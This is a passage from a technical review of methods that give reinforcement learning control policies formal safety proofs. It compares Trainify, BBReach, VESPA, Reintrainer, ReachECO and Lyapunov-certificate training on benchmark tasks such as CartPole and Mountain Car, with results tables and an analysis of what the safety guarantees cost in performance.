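The policy on the coarsest of these grids came close to the baseline's return, but neither limit could be proved for it. In this case the proof required finer boxes than good performance did, so the guarantee took more computing time but did not reduce reward. The two completed proofs took about 8 and 13 minutes. They cover a slightly weaker property than the one that ends a CartPole episode, since a pole at 0.215 radians satisfies the looser limit but counts as fallen under Gymnasium's rules.

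The search visited fewer boxes on the third grid than on the second, even though the third divides the same region into ten times as many. This may be because tighter enclosures overlap fewer neighbouring boxes, but the policies for the two grids were trained separately and may also have behaved differently.

In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, tried to limit the growth by merging boxes. Their tool, BBReach, builds the abstraction into the network as a fixed layer that replaces each input with the lower and upper bounds of its interval. To verify a policy, BBReach cuts the current set of reachable states along the grid lines, queries the network once for each piece and encloses the next states in boxes. It then merges neighbouring boxes. For example, with a distance threshold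 of 0.02, it would merge [0.08, 0.16] × [0.3, 0.4] and [0.17, 0.25] × [0.32, 0.42] into [0.08, 0.25] × [0.3, 0.42]. The merged box includes some unreachable states, but BBReach then has one box to follow instead of two.

BBReach also has more rigorous enclosures than Trainify. It describes the motion with polynomials that carry explicit error bounds, and it covers the time between decisions as well as the decision points. On B2, Tian and colleagues proved that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe region. Verisig 2.0 and another tool, Polar, failed on conventionally trained networks of the same size because their enclosures grew too large.

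The seven tasks in that study have between two and six variables. Zhang, a co-author of all three studies, describes systems with many dimensions as an open problem in the abstract of a 2022 talk, *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*. He expects that training and verifying such systems will require more sophisticated shapes than boxes. With only 100 intervals per variable, a system with ten variables has 10²⁰ boxes.

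### What Trainify and Verisig proved

The 2022 evaluation of Trainify contains 16 checks, each pairing a trained network with a property. Jin and colleagues verified their own policies with Trainify and the baselines with Verisig 2.0, then simulated both sets of policies and counted violations. In the table, "2 × 16" means two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and Trainify times are averages per round of the loop.

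| Task and network | Property | Training in seconds, Trainify / baseline | Trainify proof | Verisig 2.0 on the baseline | Baseline violations in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car, 2 × 16 | reaches the hilltop | 306 / 297 | 26.8 s | proved, 45.5 s | 0 |
| Mountain Car, 2 × 16 | faster than 0.02 near position 0.2 | 302 / 297 | 5.9 s | unsupported | 0 |
| Mountain Car, 2 × 200 | reaches the hilltop | 453 / 441 | 29.1 s | proved, 3,709 s | 0 |
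| Mountain Car, 2 × 200 | faster than 0.02 near position 0.2 | 462 / 441 | 7.1 s | unsupported | 0 |
| Pendulum, 3 × 128 | angle within 90° | 771 / 501 | 1.2 s | unsupported | 0 |
| CartPole, 3 × 64 | within limits for n steps | 135 / 101 | 3,266 s | unsupported | 12 |
| B1, 2 × 20 | reaches the goal set | 52 / 31 | 89.0 s | proved, 4.6 s | 0 |
| B1, 2 × 20 | stays in the safe region | 43 / 31 | 5.3 s | proved, 4.6 s | 0 |
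| B1, 2 × 100 | reaches the goal set | 32 / 41 | 66 s | proved, 28.2 s | 0 |
| B1, 2 × 100 | stays in the safe region | 25 / 41 | 3.8 s | proved, 28.2 s | 0 |
| B2, 2 × 20 | reaches the goal set | 17 / 9 | 1.2 s | unknown, 4.8 s | 27 |
| B2, 2 × 20 | safe until it reaches the goal | 9 / 9 | 1.3 s | unsupported | 0 |
| B2, 2 × 100 | reaches the goal set | 9 / 11 | 1.3 s | unknown, 55.3 s | 23 |
| B2, 2 × 100 | safe until it reaches the goal | 6 / 11 | 1.7 s | unsupported | 0 |
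| Tora, 3 × 100 | within bounds for n steps | 402 / 217 | 1,132 s | proved, 1,271 s | 0 |
| Tora, 3 × 200 | within bounds for n steps | 495 / 239 | 1,242 s | proved, 6,829 s | 0 |

Trainify proved all 16, and its policies had no violations in simulation. Verisig proved 8 of 16 for the baselines. It does not support six of the other eight properties. Verisig ran on the remaining two, both about reaching the goal on B2, but the result was inconclusive because its enclosure covered the goal set and some area outside it.

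Three of the eight unproved checks had violations in simulation. The B2 baselines missed the goal in some runs, and the CartPole baseline violated its property, so even a perfect verifier could not have proved these three. The other five had no observed violations, and those baselines may well be safe.

The baseline's 12 violations on CartPole seem inconsistent with its perfect average return of 500 in the same comparison. They probably came from longer runs or from start states not used in the return test.

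Trainify proved every property partly because its loop continues until it does. A fairer measure of success would include attempts that ran out of time or memory, but Jin and colleagues report no such attempts. They also don't give the number of rounds per task, so the total time is unknown. In one round on CartPole, training took 135 seconds and verification took 3,266 seconds, about 24 times as long.

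Trainify wasn't always faster either. Verisig took 4.6 seconds to prove that the smaller B1 network reaches its goal, while Trainify needed 89 seconds per round. Jin and colleagues describe the extra training time as slight on average. That is fair for Mountain Car, but training took about 54% longer per round on Pendulum and roughly twice as long on Tora.

### Returns with and without boxes

Jin and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the returns. The performance cost in the last column is positive where Trainify's average return was lower.

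| Task | Algorithm | Network | Trainify | Baseline | Performance cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | DQN | 2 × 16 | −112 | −116 | −4 |
| Mountain Car | DQN | 2 × 200 | −110 | −111 | −1 |
| Pendulum | DDPG | 3 × 128 | −131 | −133 | −2 |
| CartPole | DQN | 3 × 64 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| B1 | DDPG | 2 × 20 | −120 | −120 | 0 |
| B1 | DDPG | 2 × 100 | −117 | −118 | −1 |
| B2 | DDPG | 2 × 20 | −29 | −26 | 3 |
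| B2 | DDPG | 2 × 100 | −27 | −24 | 3 |
| Tora | DDPG | 3 × 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Tora | DDPG | 3 × 200 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Trainify did better in four cases, equally well in four and worse in two. Three of the four ties are on CartPole and Tora, where the scores may be at their maximum. The four wins are small and come from one trained policy per method and network. Retraining could easily shift a Mountain Car score by several points, so these wins don't show that training on boxes improves the return. They do make a large drop in return on Mountain Car unlikely, at least with the grids that Jin and colleagues used.

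On B2, both networks lose about 3 points from a score of about 25, or around 12%. Jin and colleagues attribute the differences in the table to floating-point errors and call them almost negligible, but rounding is unlikely to cause a loss this large, or one so similar in both networks.

The baselines may have earned more reward because they were unsafe. Both B2 baselines sometimes missed the goal set, while Trainify's policies provably always reach it. If reaching the goal from every start state lowers reward, that requirement would account for some or all of the 3-point difference.

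A later experiment makes this less likely. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, the paper on Reinfier and Reintrainer cited earlier, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) trained Trainify policies and ordinary baselines on the same six tasks. On B2 they used Trainify's original training settings for both. The baseline's average return was −20.85 and the Trainify policy's was −23.72, a difference of 2.87. This time the verifier proved that both policies always reach the goal. A safe policy could therefore get a higher return than Trainify's did, which suggests that the boxes or the training caused the loss. The standard deviations across the 100 test episodes were below 1, so chance in those episodes can't explain the gap.

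Even so, training on boxes may not have to reduce performance on B2. Tian and colleagues trained each case five times with and without their abstraction layer. The learning curves, including the one for B2, show comparable returns, and they describe the box-based policies' decisions as near-optimal. The layer added between 0.8 and 7.6 seconds of training time, depending on the task. They fixed their grid in advance, whereas Trainify's grid depends on where its properties fail. A better grid might have avoided the loss in the other two studies, but neither tested this.

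The 2021 study provides the most direct evidence on how granularity affects return. Jin and colleagues trained each policy ten times on fine, intermediate and coarse grids. On Pendulum, the three grids gave almost the same returns, even with widths of 0.01. On Mountain Car and CartPole, finer grids did better, and a CartPole policy with widths of 0.01 throughout fell well short of the baseline. These results fit the theory of state abstraction in the previous section.

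They also compared the learning curves for the fine grids with those for ordinary training. The curves were similar throughout on Pendulum and CartPole. On Mountain Car and the platoon, the policies trained on boxes lagged for part of the training and then caught up. A comparison that stopped during the lag would have found a performance cost on these two tasks, caused by a learning shortfall.

Trainify's refinement loop splits boxes where the property fails and does not check whether finer boxes would raise the return. When the property is easy to prove, the loop can therefore stop on a coarse grid with a mediocre policy. A property that is hard to prove leads to a finer grid, which may also improve the return. The user can start with a finer grid, but has to know in advance roughly how fine it should be.

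This may be what happened in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Their comparison is the closest thing to a replication of Trainify, although they developed a competing method and used different properties on several tasks. On Mountain Car, CartPole, B1 and Tora, the Trainify policies with the original settings matched the baselines almost exactly, though they failed Yang and colleagues' own safety properties on all of these except B1. On Pendulum they averaged −329, which is 186 points below the baseline's −143. With the settings Yang and colleagues had tuned for the baseline, Trainify did slightly worse, averaging −355.

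The gap is far too large to be noise from random starting angles. The standard deviations were 190 and 86, so over 100 episodes the averages are uncertain by only about 19 and 9 points. Coarse boxes may explain the gap. The property required the policy not to apply a large torque near the upright position, and the ordinary baseline already satisfied it, so Trainify may have refined its boxes very little. The 2021 results count against this explanation, since training on Pendulum worked well with widths of 0.01, unless the later comparison used a coarser grid. The networks also differed in size, and an error in setting up a competitor's tool is possible.

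These figures remain the main evidence on Trainify. Newer papers such as *VESPA* (2026) still cite it, but nobody appears to have published a full rerun with the original properties and several training runs per task. Pendulum would be the obvious place to start, because the performance loss there was −2 in one existing comparison and 186 in the other.

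## Using a verifier's counterexamples to retrain a policy

When Trainify fails to prove a property, it splits boxes and trains again. Other methods change the policy's training but not its format. They train a policy in the usual way, try to verify it, and then train it further on the counterexamples, the states where the proof failed. This further training may reduce the policy's reward, because fixing its behaviour in some states can worsen it in others.

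### VIPER and decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether the pole's angle is above 0.03 radians. Each comparison involves one variable, so the comparisons divide the state space into boxes, called leaves, and the tree takes a single action in each leaf. This makes trees easy to verify, as it does Trainify's policies. But training decides where a tree's boundaries go, so a tree may need only a few dozen boxes instead of millions.

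Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER in 2018 to obtain such trees. VIPER trains an ordinary neural network, then trains a tree to imitate it using states labeled with the actions the network would take. The tree then runs in the simulator, where its mistakes lead it to new states for the network to label. Training gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. For CartPole, Bastani and colleagues used a constraint solver to prove that their trees work correctly for the first 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds of simulated time.

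König, Marton and colleagues tested such trees over a longer horizon with the verifier they built for *VESPA*, a method for repairing tree policies. They used VIPER to extract 21 trees with up to 128 leaves and tried to prove that each one keeps the pole and cart within their limits for 200 steps. They could not prove this for any of the trees, and for 20 of them they found actual failures among 100 million randomly sampled start states.

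### High returns without a proof

Many of these trees had low returns, so their failures were expected. König and colleagues also examined six policies that averaged at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. Three were VIPER trees, and three came from SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly with PPO instead of copying a network. The verifier proved that all six policies were safe for 10 steps, but it did not prove safety for 200 steps for any of them. For one policy, it proved safety for only 27 steps.

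The failed proofs don't mean that all six policies are unsafe. For some, the verifier ran out of memory before reaching a verdict, and over-approximation can cause false alarms. But two of the VIPER trees do fail. One of them failed before step 200 from only 12 of the 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 25 million episodes.

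CartPole's return agrees with the safety property, but an average can hide rare failures. Those 12 failures lower this tree's average return by less than 0.0001 points, so removing them need not reduce the return. Ordinary training would rarely encounter them, and removing them would improve the return by almost nothing. A verifier can find such states without having to encounter them by chance.

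### How VESPA retrains a tree

VESPA starts from a trained SYMPOL tree and repeats four steps:

1. The verifier takes the set of start states and cuts it along the boundaries of the leaves. Each piece then has a single action, and the verifier computes an enclosure of its next states. It repeats this until a piece reaches the unsafe set or the horizon of 200 steps ends.
2. If a piece reaches the unsafe set, VESPA traces the violating part back through the recorded actions. In CartPole it goes back 10 steps, since a policy can't learn much from a pole that has already fallen.
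3. VESPA fine-tunes the tree with PPO for 100,000 simulation steps. Half of the episodes start from the traced-back regions and half from the ordinary start states.
4. It verifies the new tree and keeps it only if the proof got at least as far as before. Otherwise it discards the tree and fine-tunes the old one again with a different random seed.

The last step doesn't look at the return, so VESPA can accept a tree that scores much worse than the one it replaces.

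The verifier can represent the pieces as boxes or zonotopes. In two dimensions, a zonotope can be a slanted parallelogram, which captures relationships between variables that a box ignores. In the earlier Mountain Car step, a suitable parallelogram would leave out the unreachable corner that prevented the proof. But cutting a parallelogram at a leaf boundary usually leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose that shape in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for Mountain Car, where position and velocity are closely linked.

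Unlike BBReach, VESPA never merges neighbouring pieces into a larger one. It only drops a piece that lies entirely inside another piece with the same action. This keeps the enclosures tight, but the number of pieces can grow until memory runs out.

To test whether the counterexamples help, König and colleagues ran the same loop but started every fine-tuning episode from the ordinary start states. This control differs from ordinary training because it still uses the verifier to accept or reject each new tree.

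### Results on CartPole

The CartPole experiment started with 12 trained trees, each in a pruned and an unpruned version that take the same actions. König and colleagues fine-tuned each version twice with each method, giving 48 runs per method but only 12 distinct starting policies. They left out 13 other trees because the verifier ran out of memory before finding a violation. Those trees may well have been safer than the ones in the experiment.

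The property covers all of CartPole's standard start states, but only for 200 steps, while the return is measured over up to 500 steps. The verified steps in every row of the table after the first are lower bounds, because some runs had reached the memory limit.

| Rounds of fine-tuning | Verified steps, VESPA | Verified steps, control | Return, VESPA | Return, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
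| 0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 496 | 496 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 459 | 487 |
| 2 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 445 | 473 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 429 | 468 |
| 11 | 92.7 | 85.2 | 423 | 477 |

No run produced a proof for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs and 26 of the 48 control runs, so the final figures probably understate the gain from counterexamples. Memory failures had less effect on the comparison after three rounds, when VESPA had more verified steps than the control in 26 of the 48 pairs and fewer in 5.

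The control still achieved about three quarters of VESPA's gain, so much of the improvement came from further training and from using the verifier to select among the results. Counterexamples increased the number of verified steps faster, but they also reduced average return more. VESPA reached 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, with an average return of 445. The control needed ten rounds to reach that number, with an average return of 477.

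VESPA's average return was 423, which was 73 points lower than the original trees' average, but most runs lost far less. The median return was 492, so at least half of the runs stayed close to the maximum. Given the overall average, the lower half must have averaged about 350.

The fine-tuned trees are therefore provably safe for more steps at the start of an episode but fail more often before its end. Most of the original trees would be better for keeping the pole up for 500 steps, although they are not proven safe for that long either.

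### What caused the loss on CartPole

König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because fine-tuning episodes end at step 200. Training therefore does not penalize failures that would happen later. For example, a cart that drifts at 0.4 units per second is only 1.6 units from the centre after 200 steps, but it leaves the track at step 300.

This is plausible, but the control had the same limit and lost only 19 points. The limit may have affected VESPA more, because an episode that starts from a counterexample runs only for the remaining steps, which is at most 140 if the counterexample comes from step 60. Alternatively, practising on near-failures may have made the trees worse at ordinary balancing. In either case, VESPA would have accepted the worse trees because it doesn't check their return.

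A first test would be to score the existing trees on 200-step episodes, which requires no new training. If they average close to 200, the failures come after the training horizon, which is consistent with the time limit being the cause. If they score clearly lower, the time limit can't be the whole explanation.

The more decisive test would repeat the fine-tuning with 500-step episodes, both with and without counterexamples. If the loss disappeared in both cases, the time limit caused it. If VESPA still lost much more than the control, the counterexamples would be the more likely cause. A further variant could reject any tree whose return drops, to test whether VESPA can gain the extra verified steps without the loss.

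The verified step counts also depend partly on the verifier. For 18 of the trained CartPole policies, König and colleagues split the part of the start set that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes and verified each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box stayed safe beyond the step of the original violation. Many of the original violations were therefore false alarms, and dividing the start set more finely would have increased the number of verified steps without retraining. König and colleagues argue that false alarms did little harm to the fine-tuning, since training on the counterexamples clearly helped.

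### Results on Mountain Car

VESPA did much better on the continuous version of Mountain Car. The property requires the car to reach the goal within 200 steps from every standard start position. König and colleagues divided the start positions into 16,384 intervals and checked each separately. They began with six distinct trees, again in two versions each, and fine-tuned each version five times, giving 60 runs per method.

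None of the original trees satisfied the property. On average, the verifier could prove it for 55.7% of the start intervals. After at most five rounds, 53 of the 60 VESPA runs had a complete proof, compared with 46 of the control runs. Where both methods succeeded, VESPA needed 2.2 rounds on average and the control 2.7.

Here, VESPA traces each violation back to the start of the episode, because whether the car reaches the goal depends heavily on its first few actions. Fine-tuning therefore trains the tree further on the start positions that still fail. False alarms were rare in a separate check of the original trees, where 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained an actual episode in which the car missed the goal.

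The average return rose from 84 to 92, a performance cost of −8. The control also reached 92, so the improvement came from more training rather than the counterexamples, and VESPA's performance cost against the control is zero. The original trees had room to improve because König and colleagues accepted any tree that reached the goal within 200 steps in at least 10% of episodes.

Mountain Car is easier than CartPole. It has two state variables instead of four, and the verifier can stop following a piece once it lies inside the goal set, whereas in CartPole it must follow every piece until the horizon. Reaching the goal earns most of the reward in Mountain Car, so training for the property also improves the return.

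### Reintrainer

Reintrainer, the method that Yang and colleagues compared with Trainify, uses verification results to change the reward. It works with ordinary neural networks and standard algorithms. If verification fails, Reintrainer searches for the strictest version of the property that the policy satisfies. For example, if the network's output should be above 0 for certain inputs, but the verifier can only prove that it stays above −5, the gap between the two bounds is 5.

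Reintrainer then resumes training and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy violates the property. The penalty is larger when the state lies deep inside the region where the property applies, and it shrinks as the gap closes. If the policy rarely enters that region, Reintrainer adds artificial counterexamples to the training data. It stops when the verifier has proved every property and training has converged.

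The table gives average returns over 100 episodes, with Trainify using its original settings. Reintrainer's policies satisfied all of the properties.

| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Baseline | Reintrainer's performance cost | Baseline satisfied the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | −101.9 | −103.8 | −103.8 | −1.9 | no |
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | no |
| Pendulum | −132.9 | −328.9 | −142.9 | −10.0 | yes |
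| B1 | −119.1 | −122.0 | −122.0 | −2.9 | yes |
| B2 | −20.8 | −23.7 | −20.9 | −0.1 | yes |
| Tora, both networks | −50 | −50 | −50 | 0 | no |

Yang and colleagues conclude that Reintrainer guarantees the properties without a performance penalty. The returns support this for the properties they chose, but those properties constrain the policy little. The baseline already satisfied them on Pendulum, B1 and B2. The CartPole property only applies when the cart is near the left edge and moving right while the pole tips quickly to the right. The baseline never violated it during training, so correcting a policy there probably doesn't affect its score. The Mountain Car property is the earlier rule against accelerating left, which a good policy would follow anyway.

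Yang and colleagues trained one policy per method for most of these comparisons, but on Pendulum they also repeated the training 20 times for each of several penalty schemes. The baseline averaged −146.5 and the full version of Reintrainer −144.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a fixed penalty for every violation, the average was −153.7, about 7 points below the baseline. That drop is hard to attribute to chance, and it occurred even though the baseline already satisfied the property. A crude penalty can therefore lower the return even when satisfying the property doesn't require a lower return.

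Training with Reintrainer also takes longer. It took 878 seconds on Mountain Car, compared with 197 for the baseline, and 491 seconds on the smaller Tora network, compared with 33.

### Training neural policies on verified bounds

Retraining a neural network on counterexamples may never produce a proof. *ShardNet* (2026) calls this a "whac-a-mole" problem, in which making the counterexamples safe may make other states unsafe. One response is to keep training on old problem areas along with new ones.

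Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) take this approach in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They start from a policy trained with a conventional safe reinforcement learning algorithm and try to make it provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on. At each stage they store the regions that came close to being unsafe and include them in all later training.

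They also train directly on the verifier's bounds instead of on individual counterexamples. Suppose an obstacle occupies positions from a to b, and the verifier calculates that the vehicle's position after k steps lies between l and u. The penalty is

max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0)

which is zero exactly when the enclosure doesn't extend into the obstacle. With an obstacle from 2 to 3 and an enclosure from 1 to 2.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Training can reduce it by steering the vehicle away or by making the network's behaviour easier to bound, so that the enclosure shrinks. The second effect directly addresses the restriction cost, since it helps the verifier recognise safe behaviour.

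If some start states still lack a proof, Wu and colleagues train additional policies for them and choose among the policies according to where the episode starts. They tested the method on driving and drone tasks, using neural networks to approximate the dynamics. The baselines were five safe reinforcement learning algorithms that don't provide proofs. The best baseline may be a different algorithm in each column of the table.

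| Task | Verified steps | Best baseline, verified steps | Return | Best baseline, return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Lane following has by far the largest loss, at 169 points or 44%. The highest-scoring baseline was already proven safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the start region. Wu and colleagues covered the remaining 0.2% with a single policy for all start states, although they used two to four policies on three of the other tasks. They might have avoided much of the loss by keeping the high-scoring policy for most start states and training a second one for the rest, but they don't report trying this.

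Wu and colleagues describe the returns on the other four tasks as comparable to or better than the baselines. This is accurate for three of them, but on the 3D drone task the return is 23 points lower, or about 16%. The highest-scoring baseline on that task was unsafe from nearly 12% of the sampled start states, so some of that gap may result from avoiding collisions. The proof covers only 15 steps of a 500-step episode, although the policy had no failures over full episodes in simulation.

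Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use a similar penalty on enclosure growth. They also begin training with short horizons and small disturbances, because enclosures over a long horizon can at first be too large to give useful feedback.

Other recent methods use verification during training but don't necessarily prove anything about whole trajectories. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalise a policy according to how much of the state space violates a safety rule. Exact verification would be too slow to repeat throughout training, so they estimate this share from samples, with a statistical guarantee. They report fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods on standard benchmarks and robot navigation.

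*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier to correct the policy's mistakes. On the grid puzzles Frozen Lake and Sokoban, this reduced the number of training episodes by up to 70%. Counterexamples can therefore speed up learning as well as improve safety, at least in small discrete environments.

### Changing only the actions that fail

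Another way to avoid causing new violations while fixing old ones is to repair the policy without retraining it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which works with policies that take one action per cell of the state space, much like Trainify's. When the verifier finds a box that leads to a violation, ReachECO looks for a different action there. If every action fails, it goes back one step and looks for an earlier correction. A constraint solver then picks one action for each affected cell, and all other cells keep their original actions. Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends, either with a verified policy or with the answer "unknown".

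This limits how much reward can be lost, because the return can change only in episodes that pass through a changed cell. If 1% of CartPole episodes did so, the average return could fall by at most 5 points, even if those episodes lost all their reward.

Kresse and colleagues' results on other tasks fit this reasoning, though they didn't test CartPole. They verified three policies for a spacecraft docking task. After repair, two had the same average return as before, and the third improved from 3.00 to 3.06. In a cruise control task, the average return of five policies rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because the original policies sometimes caused collisions.

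Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with supervised fine-tuning on the cruise control task, giving both methods the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. Both produced verified policies, but ReachECO changed the action in about 8% of the cells and fine-tuning in about 97%. When they continued reinforcement learning with only the unsafe set, the return fell substantially in some runs, and none of the policies was completely safe in simulation.

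ReachECO's search becomes slow when a correction has to come many steps before the failure. On a smaller version of the cruise control task, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average without information about which states make a collision unavoidable, and 3 seconds with it.

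## Learning a policy together with a certificate

VESPA's verifier follows a policy forward in time, so every extra step adds work, and it often ran out of memory before reaching step 200 of CartPole. A certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every state, avoids this problem because its conditions concern only a single step. If they hold throughout a region that the system cannot leave, they hold at every later step. Many methods train the policy and the certificate together, so that training can adjust either one when a condition fails.

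### Lyapunov functions

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train neural policies together with a Lyapunov function, a certificate that resembles a measure of energy. (This is a different group from the one that developed Reintrainer.) Let x* be the goal state, such as a motionless upright pendulum, and let x′ be the state that follows x under the policy. V is a Lyapunov function on a region S if:

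- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in S.
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
- x′ lies in S whenever x does.

With κ = 0.1, V falls to about 0.5% of its starting value within 50 steps. The system therefore converges to the goal from every state in S and never leaves S on the way. S is the certified region. If it contains no unsafe states, the proof also covers safety, with no time limit. Convergence is a stronger requirement than safety alone, for which a barrier function, a certificate that the system never enters an unsafe state, is enough.

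In practice, the designer picks a box B around the goal, and S is the set of states in B where V is below a threshold ρ. Since V falls at every step, it stays below ρ, so the verifier only has to check that the next state is in B.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the state is a single number x, with x′ = x + u, and B runs from −1 to 1. When x is positive, the policy sets u = −3x, which overshoots to −2x. When x is negative, it sets u = −1.25x, which leads to −x/4. From any start, two steps halve the distance to zero, so the state always converges to zero.

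The learner (the training procedure) proposes the function V(x) = cx for positive x and V(x) = −x for negative x, which a network with two neurons can represent. With κ = 0.25, V must fall by at least a quarter at every step.

1. The learner proposes c = 1. The verifier finds a violation at x = 0.4, where the next state is −0.8 and V rises from 0.4 to 0.8.
2. The learner adds this state to its training data and raises c to 5. V now falls from 2 to 0.8 at that state. But the verifier finds a new violation at x = −0.8, where the next state is 0.2 and V rises from 0.8 to 1.
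3. With both states in its data, the learner settles on c = 3. V now falls by a third from every positive state and by a quarter from every negative one, so the verifier finds no more violations.

The certified region is still smaller than the box. From any x above 0.5, the next state is below −1 and therefore outside B. The largest usable threshold is ρ = 1.5, which gives a region from −1 to just under 0.5, or three quarters of the box. The policy also works in the remaining quarter, but the proof doesn't cover it.

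Searching for a certificate did not change this policy, so it earns the same reward as before, but a quarter of the box remains uncertified. If the learner had instead changed the policy to halve x on both sides, V with c = 1 would certify the whole box.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

When the system is noisy, V may rise on an unlucky step even under a good policy. A reach-avoid supermartingale therefore only has to fall on average. It proves that the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. The standard conditions are:

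- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every start state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V(x′) is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

To prove this, we can stop each run when it reaches the target or when V reaches 1/(1 − p). Until then V falls on average, so its average over all runs never exceeds its starting value, which is at most 1. If a fraction q of the runs stop because V reached 1/(1 − p), they alone contribute at least q/(1 − p) to that average, so q is at most 1 − p. The probability that a run continues forever is zero, because V cannot keep falling by ε on average and stay above zero. The remaining runs, at least a fraction p of the total, therefore reach the target.

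For example, let x′ = x + u + w, where w is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and let the policy be u = −x/2. Take V(x) = x², whose expected next value is x²/4 + 0.25. Suppose runs start between −1 and 1, the target is the interval from −0.6 to 0.6, and states at distance 4 or more from zero are unsafe. Then V is at most 1 at the start, falls by at least 0.02 per step on average outside the target, and is at least 16 in the unsafe states. So 1/(1 − p) can be 16, and the certificate proves success with probability at least 93.75%.

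The true probability is 100%, because a run that starts between −1 and 1 never leaves that interval. The calculation gives a lower figure because it uses only the mean and variance of the noise. It would give the same bound for bell-shaped noise with the same mean and variance, which can cause failures. With this kind of certificate, requiring a guarantee can therefore mean accepting a proven probability below the true one, as well as a smaller set of start states.

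### Training the networks

Yang and colleagues use networks for both the policy and the Lyapunov function, or a simpler quadratic function for the latter. They choose formulas for V that satisfy the first Lyapunov condition automatically. Their pendulum policy has only four layers of eight neurons. The loop works much like the one-dimensional example:

1. Starting from random states in the box, a gradient-based search looks for states that violate the conditions. It is fast but can miss violations.
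2. Training adds these states to its data and adjusts both networks to remove the violations. It also keeps the weights small, which makes the final proof easier.
3. The loop repeats, with the box growing from a small one to the full size.
4. After training, a verifier called α,β-CROWN checks every state in the box, splitting the box where its bounds are too loose. Repeated checks with different thresholds find the largest ρ it can prove.

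Training must also encourage a large region. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that V could satisfy the conditions trivially by being above ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states to check. A successful proof therefore means little unless the size of its region is known. To avoid a tiny region, both methods penalise V for being too high at states that the region should include.

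Part of the lost region can come from how the verifier sets up the problem. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then certified the largest set {V < ρ} that did not reach the box's edge. In the one-dimensional example, this would certify the region from −1 to 1/3, which is two thirds of the box instead of three quarters. Yang and colleagues require V to fall only inside the certified region and let that region extend to the edge. They applied their check to a pendulum policy already trained with DITL, a 2023 method, and certified a larger region without changing the policy. On a simulated quadrotor, the older requirement made certification impossible because the search kept finding violations during training.

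Shi and colleagues' method, CT-BaB, trains on small boxes of states instead of individual violating states. For each box, it computes an upper bound on the violation and trains the networks to lower that bound, much as Wu and colleagues train on verified bounds. If it can't prove that a box is free of violations, it splits the box in two. On cart-pole, the number of boxes grew from 12,480 to 3.8 million in 49 minutes of training. The final verifier can start from these boxes instead of splitting the whole region again.

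### Certified regions on pendulum and cart-pole

Shi and colleagues compared the region sizes of all three methods, estimating each size by counting grid points. The percentages below are shares of the box. The middle column of results is for the method of Yang, Dai and colleagues.

| Task | Size of box | DITL (2023) | Counterexample training (2024) | CT-BaB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 576 | 53 (9%) | 239 (42%) | 505 (88%) |
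| Pendulum, weaker motor | 576 | not available | 187 (33%) | 458 (79%) |
| Vehicle path tracking, loose steering limit | 36 | 14.4 (40%) | 18.3 (51%) | 20.8 (58%) |
| Vehicle path tracking, tight steering limit | 36 | not available | 10.5 (29%) | 14.0 (39%) |
| Cart-pole | 16 | 0.037 (0.2%) | not available | 1.35 (8%) |

CT-BaB's pendulum region is almost ten times as large as DITL's. Verification also became faster, taking 33 seconds for the 2024 policy with the strong motor and 1.8 seconds for CT-BaB's policy when the verifier started from the training boxes. However, CT-BaB often needs more training time.

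Yang et al. and Shi et al. measure region size and verification time, mainly against other certified controllers. Neither paper reports returns or compares its policies with ordinary reinforcement learning, so any loss in performance from certification is unknown. The Lyapunov conditions don't involve the reward, so a policy could satisfy them while using far more torque than necessary.

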